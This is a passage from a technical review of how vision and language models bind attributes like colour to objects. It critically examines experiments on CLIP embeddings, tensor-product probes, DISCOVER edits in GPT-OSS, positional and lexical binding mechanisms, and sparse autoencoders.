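The estimate of u(red cube) is the average of the vectors of all scenes that contain a red cube. Attribute vectors are estimated in the same way, and each kind of sum is then measured by how much of the variation it explains. The images come from PUG:SPARE and show pairs of coloured animals.

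| Network | R² from object vectors | R² from attribute vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| CLIP, images | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Untrained, text | 0.47 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| Untrained, images | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.34 |

The number before each slash is the result when an object has the same vector wherever it appears. The number after it is the result when the vector can depend on the object's position, for example with different vectors for the first and second objects in a caption.

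Uselis and colleagues conclude from the higher numbers that attributes explain most of the variation and objects roughly 10% more. But this comparison may overstate the role of attributes. If "red" and "cube" each have one vector for the first object and another for the second, the sum records that the first object is a red cube, so it includes binding information as well as a list of attributes. Without position, the gap for images is far larger, 0.75 against 0.30.

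The vectors for different objects also share some structure. Without position, sums of attribute vectors explain 88% of the variation among object vectors for text and 35% for images. If the 96 coloured animals had unrelated vectors, the figure would be 19%. CLIP's object vectors therefore fall between pure sums of attributes and a code that gives each combination its own unrelated vector, and the text encoder's vectors are much closer to sums.

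DINOv2, which learns without captions, gives similar results. Its object vectors explain 0.78 to 0.86 of the variation on the same images, so the structure doesn't depend on training with language.

If a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's should give the vector for the scene with the new object. Uselis and colleagues tested this by checking whether the result was closest to the vector of a real scene with the new object. This worked 100% of the time for CLIP's image vectors of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and 97% of the time when the object vectors came from pictures of single objects.

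These figures are for scenes whose objects share no attributes. When the two objects shared one, as a red cube and a red sphere do, success fell from 100% to 38%, and from 98% to 10% in a larger CLIP model. If the embedding were an exact sum of the objects' vectors, the other object would not affect the edit. Uselis and colleagues suspect that the two objects' contributions interfere. A second red object may add less "red" than the first, so subtracting the full vector for "red cube" would remove too much. This would fit their finding that weaker edits often work better when the objects share an attribute.

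Another test used more realistic pictures, generated by one of Google's Gemini models, of objects such as mugs and umbrellas with different patterns. Out of 625 possible scenes, the correct one was closest to the sum of two object vectors 54% of the time. This suggests that the additive structure persists under some natural variation, though less cleanly.

This additivity holds within one encoder but doesn't solve the matching problem. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) averaged the text vectors for a scene's separate objects and used the average to search for pictures. The correct picture was among the top ten in 9.4% of searches, compared with 23.0% for standard CLIP.

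### Subtracting the attributes

A good fit doesn't show which part of the vector a probe relies on, so Uselis and colleagues removed parts and trained new probes on what was left. They subtracted the attribute vectors of both objects in one condition and the two object vectors in another. As controls, they subtracted the vectors for the wrong attributes or objects. A scene counted as correct only if every attribute value or object present scored higher than all those absent.

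| Network and subtraction | Text: attributes (%) | Text: objects (%) | Images: attributes (%) | Images: objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, nothing | 100 | 100 | 94 | 96 |
| CLIP, attribute vectors | 6 | 99 | 5 | 85 |
| CLIP, object vectors | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| CLIP, wrong attribute vectors | 92 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| CLIP, wrong object vectors | 96 | 100 | 86 | 92 |
| Untrained, nothing | 94 | 60 | 76 | 71 |
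| Untrained, attribute vectors | 2 | 26 | 6 | 66 |
| Untrained, object vectors | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Untrained, wrong attribute vectors | 87 | 68 | 74 | 72 |
| Untrained, wrong object vectors | 83 | 93 | 78 | 88 |

Probes can still identify objects after the attribute vectors are subtracted. If each object were just the sum of its attributes, nothing would be left to distinguish a red cube and a yellow sphere from a yellow cube and a red sphere. CLIP's vectors must therefore contain an interaction remainder, which a linear probe can use to recognise particular combinations. The results hardly changed when Uselis and colleagues subtracted different attribute vectors for each position, so position alone doesn't explain them.

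The collapse in attribute decoding looks more dramatic but is less informative about CLIP, because the arithmetic almost guarantees it. Subtracting the attribute vectors gives scenes with something red nearly the same average as scenes without anything red, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns weights close to zero and does little better than chance. In the toy code with the product term, for example, subtraction puts a red apple at +0.5 and a red pear at −0.5, so the red fruit average zero, and so do the green ones. The colours are still recoverable in CLIP, since identifying a red cube also identifies its colour, but they are no longer in a form that a linear probe for colour can use.

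For the same reason, subtracting the object vectors was bound to ruin linear decoding of both objects and attributes, and it did so in the untrained networks too.

The wrong-vector controls show that subtracting just any vectors of this size would not do the same damage. But if a control always subtracts the "blue cylinder" vector when the scene contains a red cube, a probe can learn to use that subtraction as a sign of a red cube. This probably explains why subtracting the wrong object vectors raised object decoding in the untrained text network from 60% to 93%. A cleaner control would subtract vectors chosen at random for each scene.

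### How much an untrained network provides

Before any subtraction, object probes are right 60% of the time on the untrained text network and 71% on the untrained image network. Random guessing would almost never be right, because there are thousands of possible pairs of objects. The networks' random nonlinear layers mix the attributes, and a probe can learn to read combinations from the mixture, much as random networks can make the AND of two features readable.

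A high object-decoding score therefore isn't evidence that training taught a network to bind. The gap between the trained and untrained networks is more relevant, and it is much larger for text than for images. After the attributes are subtracted, object decoding is 99% for CLIP's text vectors and 26% for the untrained ones, so training makes objects much easier to decode from what remains. For images, the scores are 85% and 66%. In a second set of image runs by Uselis and colleagues, CLIP's score fell from 88% to 73% after subtraction, seven points above the untrained network's 66%. Most of the image encoder's success on this test may therefore come from its architecture and the images themselves.

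These results also seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who used linear probes and found hardly any binding information in DINOv2's summary token. The number of objects may explain the difference, since their pictures contained 18 and the ones here contain two. If the part of a vector specific to "red cube" is small, 17 other objects could easily obscure it. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes also became less accurate as objects were added, which supports this explanation.

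### Predicting the vectors of new combinations

A readable remainder might come from a reusable rule or from a separate pattern for each combination. To find out which, Uselis and colleagues define a binding function that maps a scene's description to its vector. They call this function simple if a small network can learn it from some combinations and apply it to others.

They trained an MLP with one hidden layer to predict CLIP's vectors from only a set of labels, such as "red", "cube", "yellow" and "sphere". They varied the hidden layer from 64 to 4,096 units and the share of combinations in the training data from 10% to 90%. The test scenes contained only held-out combinations. They then used linear probes, trained on CLIP's real vectors, to identify the attributes and objects in the predicted vectors.

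| Vectors to predict | Attributes correct (%) | Objects correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 97 | 17 |
| DINOv2, images | 100 | 10 |
| CLIP, text | 100 | 21 |

These are the best results across all settings, but the object scores are close to chance. Two colours and two shapes allow four combinations, so picking two at random gives the right pair one time in six. Decision-tree predictors did no better. The MLP learned what "red" and "cube" each contribute but not what is specific to a red cube, as if CLIP stored that information separately for each combination.

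Lewis and colleagues had found something similar when they trained several formulas for combining word vectors to match CLIP's image vectors. One formula, which represents adjectives as matrices, reached 99% accuracy on the training combinations of the two-object task but 0.08% on held-out ones. Adding the word vectors gave 21%, about chance.

These results don't prove that CLIP has no rule. As Uselis and colleagues acknowledge, complexity here is relative to the chosen predictor, so a rule might exist that MLPs and decision trees don't find. The predictors also had few examples to learn from, since the scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders have only 24 combinations and PUG:SPARE has 96.

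If each encoder stores combinations case by case, there is no reason for the image and text vectors of an unfamiliar combination to match. Uselis and colleagues suggest that this may explain CLIP's failures. It explains the linear map's failure on brown cubes well. But CLIP also confuses "the black jacket and the blue sky" with "the blue jacket and the black sky", and black jackets and blue skies are both familiar. For common combinations, the lack of incentive during training is the better explanation, especially since a linear map can correct many of the errors.

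### Training encoders that can bind

To see whether such failures are inevitable, Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch. One encodes a scene of one or two objects, and the other encodes a query, either an attribute value or a whole object. Both take symbols instead of pictures or ordinary text, and each outputs a 512-dimensional vector. As in CLIP, the cosine between the two vectors is the match score. The test scenes contain only held-out combinations, and the model must rank the real objects above objects made by swapping their attribute values.

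These models can learn to bind, provided they see enough combinations:

- With 400 possible combinations, they needed about 50% in training, or 200.
- With 2,500 or more, accuracy became high at about 30%, which is 750 combinations out of 2,500.
- With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage went from 30% to 40%, or from 37,500 to 50,000 combinations.

The required share falls as the number of possible combinations grows, but the absolute number rises. Recognising single attributes took much less data.

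CLIP's training data covers far fewer of the possible combinations, since most pairs of adjectives and nouns never occur in captions from the web. But the new models were also trained on queries for whole objects, with swapped objects among the wrong answers, which gave them an incentive CLIP lacks to bind attributes to objects. The experiment therefore shows that coverage matters when this incentive is present, but not whether coverage would be enough without it.

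The results count against the claim that no CLIP-like model can bind. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that a space based on cosine similarity can't both represent the basic content of pictures and tie attributes to objects. Early in their proof, they look for the vector that is most similar to the two things in a picture and least similar to everything else, and conclude that the picture's vector must be the sum of the vectors for each thing. But their condition for recognising content requires only that things present score higher than things absent, and many other vectors satisfy it. The models that Uselis and colleagues trained recognise both attributes and whole objects using only cosine similarity.

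### A multiplicative rule

Small MLPs can predict the vectors of the models that generalise, even for held-out combinations, so their binding functions are simple in the sense used above. Uselis and colleagues also tried three explicit formulas. For a scene with a red apple first and a green pear second, these are:

- Additive: u(red) + u(apple) + u(green) + u(pear)
- Products within objects: the additive formula + v₁(red) ⊙ v₁(apple) + v₂(green) ⊙ v₂(pear)
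- Global product: the additive formula + v₁(red) ⊙ v₁(apple) ⊙ v₂(green) ⊙ v₂(pear)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates, and the subscripts indicate that an attribute value has different v vectors for the first and second objects. All three formulas predicted attributes well, but the additive one necessarily failed on objects. Both multiplicative formulas predicted held-out objects, and the global product did best, especially when there were many possible combinations. The global product also worked for encoders trained on pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, even with noise and overlapping objects. On CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered the attributes but almost none of the objects.

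Across about 500 models trained with different settings, those that generalised better also fitted the global product better. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model with irregular vectors for new combinations will fit any regular formula badly. The comparison shows that these models combine attributes by a reusable, nonadditive rule, which coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication may only approximate.

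The global product also differs from the structure found in CLIP, where the vector for a scene is close to a sum of one vector per object. The global product multiplies attributes of both objects together, so replacing the apple changes a term that also depends on the pear. This formula best fits the models trained from scratch, which follow a learnable rule. These predictors could not learn a rule for CLIP's objects.

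## Tensor products and binding signals inside transformers

CLIP has to fit a whole scene into one vector, but inside a transformer every token has its own vector. The network can therefore keep "red" and "apple" in separate vectors with matching labels, or copy both into one vector and combine them there by a rule.

### Roles, fillers and unbinding

Smolensky's tensor-product code multiplies each filler, such as a word, by its role, such as subject, and adds up the products. Unbinding can recover a role's filler exactly even when the role vectors overlap.

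For "cats chase dogs", let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0.6, 0.8), and ignore the verb. With one row per filler coordinate and one column per role coordinate, the products and their total are:

| | cats ⊗ subject | dogs ⊗ object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Row 2 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Unbinding with the subject vector itself, as in the earlier example with fruit, gives (1, 0.6), which is "cats" plus 0.6 times "dogs". The vector (1, −0.75) works better because it gives 1 when applied to "subject" and 0 when applied to "object". Applied to the total, it gives (1, 0), which is "cats". For "dogs chase cats", the rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and the same vector gives (0, 1), which is "dogs".

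Unbinding takes only weighted sums, so a linear probe can do it. A probe for "cats is the subject" weights the four numbers in the total by (1, −0.75, 0, 0), and a probe for "dogs is the subject" by (0, 0, 1, −0.75). Both sets of weights are products of a filler vector and the same unbinding vector. If a network uses this kind of code, the directions of many separate linear probes should break down into a smaller set of shared vectors.

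### A tensor-product probe for Othello

Lee and colleagues looked for such shared vectors in the Othello-playing network. The roles are the 64 squares, and the fillers are three "colours": empty, the current player's stone and the opponent's stone. Their tensor-product probe has a 52-coordinate vector for each square, a two-coordinate vector for each colour, and a linear map that turns the network's 512 coordinates into a table of 52 rows and two columns. Unbinding the table with a square's vector and a colour's vector gives the score for that colour on that square. The probe matches the 99% accuracy of 192 separate linear directions with 57.5% of the parameters.

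If the square vectors have 64 coordinates, every square can have a coordinate to itself. The table then has a separate row for each square, and the linear map can store the old linear probes in those rows. Two columns are enough for three colours because only the differences between the three scores affect the answer. A full-size tensor-product probe can therefore reproduce any set of linear probes, so only a compressed probe, with fewer than 64 coordinates per square, can provide evidence of shared structure.

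Most of the saving behind the 57.5% figure comes from dropping redundant directions. Only differences between scores matter, so 128 of the 192 directions would be enough even without any sharing between squares. Those 128 directions take 65,536 parameters, and the compressed probe has 56,582, or 86% as many.

Lee and colleagues also compared their probe with linear probes compressed by truncated singular value decomposition, a generic method that keeps the directions that best reproduce the probes' weights. With about as many parameters as the tensor-product probe, the compressed probes reached only 85%, and they needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. But Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probes after training, whereas they trained the tensor-product probe for accuracy within its limits. A linear probe trained under the same limit on parameters would be a fairer comparison.

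A bigger problem is that high probe accuracy can't show that the network builds its board from reusable parts. In one of their controls, they gave each of the 192 square-colour pairs a random vector and represented a board as the sum of 64 of these. This is a dedicated code in which the pairs share nothing, yet a tensor-product probe reached 99% accuracy on it too.

The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. In the probe trained on the Othello network, about 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to squares adjacent to it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the random code. The network thus seems to represent nearby squares in related ways, rather than giving each square an unrelated direction.

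Editing the network's representation with the probe's vectors can also change the moves it predicts. Lee and colleagues replaced one square's colour in the representation and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. Edits with ordinary linear probes worked about as well, so the experiment shows that the network uses these directions, but not that it uses the factors into which the probe splits them. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network computes tensor products.

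### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

A probe can succeed by reading a small part of a vector. McCoy and colleagues try to reconstruct the whole vector instead, with a method called DISCOVER:

1. Choose a set of roles, such as "first word" and "second word", or "subject" and "object".
2. Train a vector for each filler and each role, plus a linear transformation, so that the resulting tensor-product code matches the network's vectors as closely as possible.
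3. Put the vectors from this formula back into the network in place of its own, and check whether it still gives the right answers.

On small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the formula worked almost perfectly when each role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right. In ten copies of the network, the lowest accuracy was 99.98%. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours did worse, although it had 729 roles instead of 21, so extra parameters alone don't explain the good fit.

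McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They assumed that the vector for the full stop encodes the sentence before it, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, whether it received the model's own vector or the formula's. For more complex sentences, it often did better with the formula's vectors. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96% with the formula's vectors and 71% with the model's own.

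McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure that the formula captures exactly. The rest may indeed be noise, but it could also include interactions between words, which the formula leaves out by design. It represents "The red apple fell" roughly as

red ⊗ subject-adjective + apple ⊗ subject-noun + fell ⊗ verb

plus a constant. Because it multiplies "red" only by its role and not by "apple", it is an additive code for an adjective and a noun in fixed positions. When the formula succeeds, it suggests that the model doesn't need anything specific to the combination for that task, although a small interaction remainder could still be present.

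The decoder in the full-stop experiments was a separate network, so those experiments don't show whether a language model itself uses this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS by replacing the vectors of the variable part of the input at every layer and letting the model finish the task. The six tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. With the best set of roles, average accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below the unmodified model's.

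In those roles, each token's vector encodes the token itself and everything before it. The vector for "apple" in "The red apple fell" would therefore also contain "red", with a role that depends on the positions of both words. Schemes in which each token encoded only itself did worse. Information about a combination thus seems to accumulate as a sum in the later word's vector.

### Moving an adjective

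If the formula is right, subtracting one word-role product and adding another should make the model behave as if it had read a different sentence. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS sentences such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and asked it to put them in the present tense. They subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's adjective in every token's vector where the formula implied a change. In 98% of such edits, the model responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving a whole relative clause worked in 96% of cases, and moving a prepositional phrase in 89%. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90%.

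These edits might have changed only the adjective's place in the word order. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that make the same change in word order but different changes in grammar:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

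In both cases, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. The right edit succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. The other sentence's edit succeeded at most 7% of the time in 12 of 16 comparisons, though its success rate reached 61% in one. The roles in GPT-OSS therefore largely reflect grammar. In the full-stop vectors of the seven models, however, roles based on word order fitted better than grammatical ones, so the best description depends on the token and the task.

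Editing only the adjective's own vectors was much less effective than a full edit at moving the adjective, but almost as effective at replacing one word with another. A word's identity seems to matter mainly at its own token, while information about its role is spread over the tokens that follow.

### Words in roles that the formula has never seen

The models might still have a separate vector for each word in each role, such as one for "doctor as subject" and another for "doctor as object". To find out, McCoy and colleagues applied their withheld-pair test, described earlier, to the seven language models.

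They compared the results with the best score possible if the network had no systematic rule. Suppose a list contains three word-position pairs that are new to the formula. A decoder that placed every other word correctly would still have three words to fit into three slots. There are six ways to do this, so a guess would be right one time in six. For n new pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

In all seven models, the formula clearly beat this baseline at most layers, although it sometimes failed to at the first layer. The exact scores come from the data used to tune the method, so they may be slightly optimistic. With five unseen pairs, the formula scored 86% for Gemma 3, 90% for Llama 3.1 and 86% for OLMo 2, against a baseline of 0.8%. For GPT-OSS with two unseen pairs, it scored 94–100% on five of the six tasks, but only 43% on arithmetic, below the baseline of 50%.

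These results are good evidence against a code that gives every word-role pair an unrelated vector. They also rule out a plain sum of word vectors, which ignores word order. But the evidence depends on a penalty that pushes the formula to use few coordinates. Without it, the scores for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 were all 0%. As with the full-size Othello probe, a formula with enough coordinates can fit the familiar pairs by giving each its own vector, without finding a rule that predicts new ones. The failures without the penalty therefore don't count against a systematic code.

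The language models themselves had presumably been trained on these common words in all these roles, so the results concern the structure of their vectors, not their ability to handle new combinations. A model could also pass the test while storing a few dedicated vectors in addition to a general rule. Many different ways of multiplying and compressing vectors would pass too, since DISCOVER can imitate all of them. The test can't identify the roles, so McCoy and colleagues had to propose them, and a formula can succeed with roles that are more detailed than the network's own.

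Testing "red apple" still needs an experiment that holds out pairs of words rather than pairs of a word and a role. Researchers could fit the formula to sentences with red pears and green apples, then use it to predict the vectors for sentences with red apples. A consistent error on red apples would be an interaction remainder. McCoy and colleagues filled their templates with nearly interchangeable words, so they did not test phrases like "red wine", where a remainder seems most likely.

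### Labels, positions and pointers

The roles in DISCOVER mean the same thing in every sentence. A network could also use temporary labels, like t(1) and t(2) in the earlier example with a red apple and a green pear. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt proposed that language models do this, and called the labels binding IDs. According to *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025), they found that the model adds the same low-dimensional code to the vectors for a name, such as "Alice", and that person's attribute, such as "lives in Shanghai". Editing the code can make the model assign the attribute to a different person.

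That work used texts with only two or three such pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested up to 20 and found that the model's method becomes more complicated. They distinguish three ways to answer a question like "What does Tim love?":

- The positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth pair, and retrieves the food from the fourth pair.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the food that is tied to the name "Tim".
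- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already found.

The third mechanism is necessary because a token's vector can't include information from later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can contain "Tim", but not the reverse, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea".

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two texts and copied the vector of the last token from the second run into the first:

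| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

If the copied vector contains a position, the model should answer "jam", which is in the second pair of the first text. If it contains the name "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If it has no effect, the answer should remain "tea". The model could also answer "pie" because the copied vector already contains the answer itself instead of a pointer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a further experiment to rule this out.

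With 20 pairs, position almost fully determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the indicated position, as one would expect if neighbouring positions have similar labels. Feng and Steinhardt had already noticed that the model has trouble distinguishing labels whose vectors are close together.

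The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. An account combining all three mechanisms predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. Language models therefore seem to use labels as well as copied content, and the balance between them depends on where a pair appears in the text.

None of the three mechanisms requires a vector for the combination "Tim and tea". The positional mechanism needs only matching labels. The lexical mechanism needs the vector for "tea" to include "Tim", but the model could add the name in a separate role, as in McCoy and colleagues' formula.

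### Colour information at the shape's token

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with coloured shapes in *Seeing to Generalize*. They trained a small transformer on texts that list pairs such as "red circle" and "green triangle", then assign an item to each shape, and end with a question about which item goes with a colour. If the circle is item A, the answer for "red" is A.

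After training on text with up to eight shapes, the network was perfect on lists of that length but right only 37.2% of the time on longer ones. It relied almost entirely on position. The token for "red" in the question picked up the position of "red" in the list of pairs, the token for "circle" in the list of items picked up the position of "circle", and the network matched the two positions. It answered questions about red circles without combining "red" and "circle" in one vector, and linear probes found little information about colour at the shape tokens.

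Buzeta and colleagues then trained the network on pictures of the shapes, followed by a mixture of pictures and text. This raised its accuracy on longer texts to 69.5%, and the copying test now showed mostly the lexical mechanism, which they call symbolic. Probes could also recover the colour from the shape's token; the network had started to copy "red" into the vector for "circle". It then used the colour to find the item in some runs and the shape in others.

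Their explanation is that positions in a picture are arbitrary, so a network that processes pictures has to match colours and shapes by content. Pictures also expose the network to longer inputs, since each one adds many tokens, and this could explain the gain instead. To test this, they inserted meaningless tokens into the text, which raised the text-only network's accuracy to 57.5%. Longer inputs therefore explain at most part of the gain.

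But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. According to the training details, the image-trained networks also went through the stage with meaningless tokens, and then, before seeing any pictures, practised an extra text task in which they named the shape that goes with a colour or the colour that goes with a shape. This task could itself encourage a network to bring colour and shape together. A better control would be a network that practises the extra task for just as long but sees no pictures.

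Results from the Qwen family of language models are similar but weaker. Buzeta and colleagues compared three text-only models with their vision-language counterparts and measured how often the copying test indicated the symbolic mechanism relative to the positional one. From the text-only to the vision-language model, the ratio rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. Colour was also easier to decode at the shape's token in the vision-language models. But unlike the small network, all three text-only models already relied more on the symbolic mechanism than on the positional one. The paired models may also differ in ways other than their exposure to images.

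### Do two patches belong to the same object?

In a vision transformer, a binding signal could mark all the patches of an object as belonging together. Li and colleagues looked for one by training probes on pairs of patches from photographs, with the question of whether both patches show the same object. They call this property IsSameObject. The linear probe adds up a score for each patch:

w·x + w·y + b

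where x and y are the two patches' vectors. The quadratic probe multiplies them instead, by projecting each patch onto a smaller set of directions and taking a weighted dot product of the results.

From the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards, quadratic probes clearly beat linear ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the network represents the property in quadratic form. But the linear probe could hardly have succeeded whatever the network represented. Take two patches of an apple, a₁ and a₂, and two of a pear, p₁ and p₂. With the linear probe,

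score(a₁, a₂) + score(p₁, p₂) = score(a₁, p₁) + score(a₂, p₂)

so, as with XOR, no threshold can separate the same-object pairs from the mixed ones. Even if every patch had a simple label for its object that a linear probe could read, comparing two labels would still take multiplication. The advantage of quadratic probes therefore follows from the question and says little about the format of the representation.

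The differences between models are more informative. A probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. The best layer of each model gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gain over always answering "different" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled images | 84.2 | 11.6 |
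| CLIP | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 3.7 |

MAE is a vision transformer trained differently from the others, so its low score suggests that the signal in DINOv2 comes from training and not just from the architecture. The score also helps answer the objection that a probe could do well by estimating the distance between patches, since neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object. If distance alone were enough to reach 90%, the probe should have done better on MAE, unless patch positions are hard to read from MAE.

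Position may still serve as the label. Li and colleagues placed identical red cars in one image and compared corresponding patches, such as the same part of the same wheel. The differences between cars formed a separate cluster for each pair of cars, along a few directions. Since the patches looked the same, these directions distinguish one car from another. But the cars also stood in different places, and a shift in position would produce similar clusters. In later layers, the model increasingly grouped all the red cars together. Position also became harder to decode, as expected if the network used position to tell the cars apart.

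To see whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses, shuffled it among the patches of an image, and trained new readouts to outline objects. The overlap between predicted and true outlines, averaged over objects, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Giving all patches of an object the same average signal instead raised the overlap to 37.0%. Shuffling also increased DINO's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. Shuffling a random part of the same size might also do some damage, so that comparison would be useful. Li and colleagues say that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance.

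### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts disagree about what the vector for "apple" contains after a model has read "the red apple". McCoy and colleagues best reproduced GPT-OSS's behaviour with a formula in which later tokens contain earlier words. In Buzeta and colleagues' text-only network, the shape's token contained little about the colour. The two networks differ greatly in size and training, so both findings may be right. The results for text-only Qwen models are harder to reconcile. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a lexical mechanism in these models, which requires one item's vector to contain the other item, whereas Buzeta and colleagues report that colour is hard to decode at the shape's token.

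Probes for colour at the token "apple", in texts that mention several coloured fruits, could separate the possibilities. The table assumes that a researcher trains the probe on some combinations and tests it on others:

| What the vector for "apple" contains besides "apple" | Colour probe on familiar combinations | Colour probe on held-out combinations | Effect of changing "green" to "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
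| Only a label or position | No better than guessing among the colours in the text | The same | None |
| "Red", added in its own role | Succeeds | Succeeds | The same vector for every fruit |
| The product of "red" and "apple" | Succeeds | Depends on how similar the fruit vectors are | Depends on the fruit, but follows a rule |
| A dedicated vector for "red apple" | Succeeds | Fails | Differs unpredictably between fruits |

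A model that mixes mechanisms could produce intermediate results, so it would help to run these tests separately for phrases at the beginning, middle and end of a long list. If Gur-Arieh and colleagues are right, copied content has the most influence for phrases in the middle.

The same approach would work for patches. A researcher could compare pairs of patches that are equally far apart and look equally similar, but differ in whether they belong to the same object. A probe that succeeds on such pairs must use more than position and appearance. To find out whether the signal is a reusable label, the researcher could train the probe on pictures of some kinds of object and test it on pictures of other kinds.

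## Whether sparse autoencoders and neurons reveal attributes or combinations

Every test so far starts from labels that a researcher has chosen, such as "red" and "apple", but a network may use units that nobody thought to label. Researchers can look for these units without labels by training a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break representations down into recurring parts, or by examining single neurons. Either method can find a unit that responds only to red apples, but a unit found with an SAE may be an artifact of the method rather than something the original network uses.

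### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has a dictionary, which is a long list of directions, and describes each representation as a weighted sum of a few of them. It works as follows:

1. The encoder turns a representation h into one number per dictionary entry: f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc). ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most entries are inactive.
2. The decoder multiplies each active entry's direction by its number and adds up the results: ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec.
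3. Training adjusts all the weights to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(sum of the numbers in f) as small as possible.

The first part of this loss measures the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours descriptions with few active entries, and λ sets its strength. The directions usually have length 1, because otherwise longer directions and smaller activations could lower the penalty without reducing the number of active entries. After training, a researcher names each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.

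Researchers turned to SAEs because of superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues (2023), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, explain that this can work if few features are active at once, because one can then tell which features produced a given vector. Chris Olah (2023) contrasts superposition with composition, another reason a concept may involve many neurons. "Red apple" may involve several neurons because "red" and "apple" each have their own. SAEs are meant to undo superposition, but their sparsity penalty can also hide composition.

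### Why a "red apple" entry can be cheaper

In the additive toy code, a red apple has the vector (1, 1, 0). Two dictionaries with four entries each can reconstruct all four combinations perfectly:

| Dictionary | Description of a red apple | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green, apple, pear | 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Red apple, red pear, green apple, green pear | 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 1.41 |

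The combination dictionary has a 29% lower penalty, so training favours it, although the code contains nothing specific to red apples.

With more attribute values, an SAE needs more entries to cover every combination than to cover every attribute value. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". The same network could therefore seem to encode attributes or combinations depending on the SAE's size.

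In the toy code with the product term, the penalty is also lower for combination entries, at 1.5 per object against 2.5 for separate colour, fruit and product entries. An SAE could therefore produce the same four named entries for both codes, but the entries' directions differ. In the additive code, the "red apple" direction minus the "green apple" direction is (1.41, 0, 0), and the two pear entries give the same result. With the product term, the differences are (1.33, 0, 0.67) for apples and (1.33, 0, −0.67) for pears. A researcher who finds combination entries can compare these differences before drawing conclusions about the network.

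### Composed features in a toy network

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether SAEs learn such entries. The network had only two hidden coordinates and four input features, paired like two colours and two shapes. Each input contained one feature from each pair. The network learned to put the members of a pair in opposite directions and the two pairs at right angles, as in the additive toy code. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the hidden coordinates.

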